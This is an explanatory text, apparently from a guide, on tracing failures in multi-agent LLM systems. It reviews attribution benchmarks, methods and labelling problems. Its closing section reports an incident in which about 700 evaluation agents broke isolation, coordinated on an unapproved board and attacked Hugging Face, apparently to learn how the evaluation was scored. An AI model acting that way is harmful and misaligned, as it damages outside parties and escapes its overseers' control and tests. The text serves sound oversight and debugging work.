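Some runs fail without an error message, so the developer may not know which records to open. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied such failures in simulated airline and retail customer service. A language model that judged the transcripts called 99% of the runs failures, which made its verdicts useless. Comparing the agent's activations with those from successful runs worked better. Given one failed run and one successful run, this method ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 72% for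 counting steps. But if 5% of runs fail and an alarm based on this method also flags 10% of the successful ones, three in four alerts are false. The method can therefore help the developer choose which records to read first, but the developer still has to read them.

### Recording the work that remains

A bridge that nobody worked on leaves no actions to log. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a record called iCORE that also covers unfinished work. It has three parts, written X = (G, Q, Π):

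- G contains the agents' actions and outputs, and which action used which output.
- Q contains the obligations, meaning the pieces of work that the task requires. Each has an assigned agent, if there is one, and a status such as open, blocked, submitted, accepted or rejected.
- Π links the two by giving the action and the evidence behind every change in Q.

For bridge 7, an agent could move the load figure from "submitted" to "accepted" only with valid evidence, such as the inspection page and a reviewer's approval. If the county later withdrew that inspection, a program could list every accepted figure that depended on it. If the agents forgot a bridge, its obligation would stay open and the system could not accept the report. This works only if the developer creates the obligations from the county's register. If the orchestrator creates them from its own faulty list, any bridge missing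 from that list will also be missing from Q.

iCORE scores a run on two properties. One is the share of the work whose claims all trace back to recorded actions and valid evidence. The other is the share assigned to an agent that no available alternative would clearly beat. The average of the two is the quality score. A high score does not guarantee a correct result, because a poor check can accept bad evidence.

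Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the record, both with the same information. The passive version only monitored the run. The active version also alerted agents to anything unsupported, poorly assigned or stalled, and blocked any repair that would lower the quality score.

| | Controlled runs | Runs with a real language model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, passive → active | 0.684 → 0.799 | 0.586 → 0.850 |
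| Task performance, passive → active | 0.638 → 0.789 | 0.356 → 0.667 |
| Task performance, best system without the full record | 0.671 | 0.495 |
| Matched episodes | 90 | 18 |

The gains were larger with a real model, but the evidence for them is weaker. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is tiny by current standards, and it could only choose from a limited set of proposals. The controlled runs cover more tasks and kinds of planted failure, but they don't show how language models respond to the feedback.

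The task performance figures are more informative than the quality scores, because the active version was designed to protect the quality score. The passive version kept the full record but did worse than the best system with only part of it, so the improvement came from acting on the record, not just keeping it. The experiment did not measure whether the record helps a person trace a mistake faster.

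### What counts as the cause

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a wrong final result. The first error an investigator sees is often the consequence of an earlier one. For example, an engineer may notice a wrong value, 44, in the summary table, which the assembling agent copied correctly from a section. The section's writer took the value from a worker, and the worker read an old record because the orchestrator had pointed it to the wrong folder. Correcting only the table would leave the wrong folder in the instructions for the next report.

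The earliest error in the log may not be the cause of a wrong result, because agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. For example, a worker may misread a figure and correct it three steps later, and the final report may still be wrong for an unrelated reason.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the cause of a failed run as its earliest decisive error. A mistaken action is a decisive error if the run would succeed once that action was corrected, with the earlier steps left unchanged and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too.

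Taken literally, this rule nearly always selects the first mistake in the run, even a harmless one, because correcting it makes all the later steps correct too. The annotators instead looked for the most severe mistake. Other researchers use different rules, which can select different steps.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find the missing character in a short program. At step 8, one agent returned incomplete definitions from the web. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them. At step 12, a third agent invented an answer from them, and the system returned "k" instead of the correct answer, a backtick. The earliest mistake was at step 8, but *DCFA* attributes the failure to step 12 because correcting that step would have helped most. Naagarajan and Streif instead look for the step after which success is no longer possible. Arguably,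 no step before the final answer fits that description, since the agents could have looked up the definitions again.

### Reading, halving and comparing

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 are short runs by teams that an algorithm assembled. The other 58 are runs of up to 130 steps by Magentic-One, a hand-built system. Human experts labelled the agent and step responsible for the failure in each run.

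GPT-4o then looked for the cause in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the two parts of the benchmark, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
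| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but with this method it found the exact step less often than random guessing would. Even the best method for finding steps beat random guessing by less than three percentage points. On the longest logs, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy.

Halving works well in ordinary programming because a developer can run a test at the midpoint and learn for certain whether the fault is already there. In this experiment, the model had to judge from the text. If it chooses the right half 80% of the time, it will get all seven choices in a 128-step log right only 21% of the time. An engineer with saved outputs can check the midpoint reliably. To trace the 44 tonnes, they could first compare the worker's note with the current inspection record. If the note is right, the mistake came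 later; otherwise, it came earlier or in the note itself.

*CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a new failure with known ones. This makes sense because a system that keeps the same instructions and tools tends to fail in the same ways. A model summarises each group of similar, labelled failures as a short pattern that gives their typical signs, the conditions that led to them and advice on spotting them. When a new run fails, *CORRECT* retrieves the patterns whose text is most similar and gives them to the model that reads the log.

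On the hand-built part of Who&When, the patterns raised GPT-5's accuracy in finding the exact faulty step from 8.6% to 17.2%, or from about five runs to ten. With five irrelevant patterns, GPT-5 still reached 12.1%, or about seven runs, so part of the gain doesn't depend on finding a matching failure. A developer also needs labelled failures before having any patterns to retrieve.

### Graphs of causes and reruns

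DCFA has a model list the suspicious steps, then draw a graph of how steps led to one another. It adds an arrow from one step to a later one only if the model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model proposes a cause from this graph, and a second stage examines the steps connected to that cause.

To compare those steps, DCFA writes a corrected version of the whole run. It then asks a model what the result would be if only the first i steps were corrected. Let S(i) be the similarity between that predicted result and the right answer. The contribution of step i is

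ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

The method follows the arrows forwards and backwards towards the steps with the largest positive contributions. Averaged over six models and both parts of Who&When, it found the right step 32.7% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the best earlier method in the same test. About two-thirds of the gain came from the graph, and the other 2.7 points came from the second stage. The second stage also increased the time per run from 32 seconds to about 300.

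DCFA does not rerun the agents, so its scores depend on a model's prediction of what they would have done. It also needs the right answer, which the engineer may not have. And a measure of similarity in meaning could give "40 tonnes" and "44 tonnes" nearly the same score.

*DoVer* (2025) describes a system that reruns the agents to test its hypothesis about what caused a failure. It changes the suspected step and continues the run from there to see whether the result improves. This applies the dependence test described earlier to a failed run. The system can only continue from that step if it saved its complete state there, and adding this ability to an existing system took considerable work.

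As in the dependence test, one rerun is not enough, because agents may succeed on a second attempt by chance. When Yu and colleagues restarted failed runs from randomly chosen steps, 10% succeeded. Restarting from the steps CORRECT had identified raised this to 20%.

### How far accuracy has improved

The next table shows how often different methods found the exact step on Who&When.

| Method | 58 hand-built runs | 126 algorithm-generated runs |
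|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 8% | 20% |
| Always name the last or the first step, whichever does better | 12% | 16% |
| CORRECT with GPT-5 | 17% | 38% |
| DCFA with its best model for each part | 24% | 53% |
| Best published results in Naagarajan and Streif's audit | 28% | 52% |

Accuracy has clearly improved, but 24% and 28% of the hand-built runs differ by only about two runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts among the methods it compares, with some trade-off in naming the right agent.

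Results on other test sets are higher. *BLADE* (2026) reports finding the right step 57.6% of the time and the right agent 66.8% of the time, averaged over five sets that include deliberately planted failures. In the same test, reading the whole log found the right step 52.0% of the time, less than six points below BLADE's method. *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9% for the step and 81.6% for the agent on its main test set. These figures come from different failures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

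Finding the cause of a failure seems to be harder when several agents share the work. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, a newer and larger collection, because existing methods already find the causes of nearly all their failures. It tests on 1,750 multi-agent runs instead. The two kinds of run may differ in other ways, but the difference in difficulty is a reason not to assume that splitting a task makes its failures easier to trace.

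Developers can use an approximate answer about which step caused a failure. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labeled one, the method that reads the whole log was right on 43% of the hand-built runs. An engineer could then read about eleven steps instead of a hundred. The methods were often wrong about individual runs, but they did identify the agent that failed most often across all the hand-built runs.

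### Whether the labels are right

All these scores assume that the human labels are correct. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Yu and colleagues write that the experts disagreed more than half the time, but Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement only on the cases that an expert had already marked as uncertain. The experts discussed those cases until they agreed.

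For TraceElephant, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports the annotators' agreement before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. A common rule of thumb treats 0.8 as reliable and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so the step labels fall slightly short, and a method that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong.

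Many failures also have several causes. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another collection of failed runs, annotators marked more than one error in 81% of 143 runs, with an average of four. Benchmarks that accept only one step give no credit for finding another real cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore keeps annotators' different views instead of reducing them to one label.

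Naagarajan and Streif also found that labelling conventions can make a simple rule look skilful. In their airline and retail tests, many agents simply gave up, and the label then marked the point where they stopped. On one set of retail runs, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time without reading anything. They recommend reporting

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed-position rule.

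They also checked whether each failure had a step that made success impossible, by testing whether the correct actions could still reach the goal afterwards. Only 66 of 596 failures with one small model had such a step. On another benchmark, where GPT-4.1 handled telecom requests, 87% of failures did. A developer should therefore allow "no single decisive step" as an answer.

A further problem is that some of the Magentic-One runs crashed, as described earlier, and the surrounding software then supplied the final answer. In their study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the labels for 25 of these crashed runs attribute the failure to the orchestrator in four cases and to another agent in 21, usually the one that browses the web. Those agents may have made real mistakes before the crash, but the labels cannot show that no agent wrote the final answer.

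### Where errors enter long runs

The same study looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure, without using the Who&When labels. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through a run, and its effect became visible after a further 67% of the run. In the 88 Who&When runs, the fault was at the labelled step in 40 cases, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it was earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on.

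Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults, and invented facts or results for 26%. Another 11% came from agents misreading or dropping something they had received. In ten runs, the manager passed its team a garbled or different task, so the workers never saw the real question.

Labels that describe only the symptom can hide different underlying faults. The study found five kinds of fault among the 44 runs that fitted MAST's category of incorrect verification. In some runs, a checker had approved an invented fact, and in others it had checked the answer to the wrong task.

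Agents, tools or other checkers noticed that something was wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the agents were going in circles and made a new plan that still contained the belief behind the loop. The study also estimated which controls would have reached the faults:

| Control | Runs where it would have reached the fault |
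|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the worker did not use | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed before work starts | 67% |
| Checking a belief against the actual files, pages or systems | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when work stalls | 40% |
| A source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Requiring a source was the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other control, mainly because it would have stopped invented facts. Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the restored agents would have repeated the fault because it was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule.

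These estimates come from Claude reading the logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls added. The 74% for a separate judge may be especially optimistic, because a judge on the same base model might overlook the same evidence. But the faults tended to occur early, which supports the earlier advice to check the plan and the workers' instructions first. If a fault enters the bridge report at the same relative point, it will usually do so before most of the sections are written.

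### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to trace a failure involving far more agents than the runs in these benchmarks. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

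METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August 2026 as a *Brief independent investigation*. The investigators could establish that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The motive was less certain. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked, not at stealing the answers. Investigators have to infer a motive from what agents wrote and did, and experiments described earlier show that models often omit influences on them from their reasoning.

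With 700 participants, there may be no single agent or step to blame. The attack would probably have continued without any one agent, so a test that changes one agent at a time could wrongly clear all of them. An investigator would learn more by changing a condition the agents shared, for example rerunning the evaluation in a sealed environment without the board.

The case also shows why a developer should log the planned handoffs and every other place where agents can leave information. Votes and separate reviews depend on the agents' isolation, and the developer cannot confirm from a design document that the agents stayed isolated during the run. If two bridge workers both report 44 tonnes, and the log shows that one had read the other's notes in a shared folder, the developer should not count their answers as independent votes.
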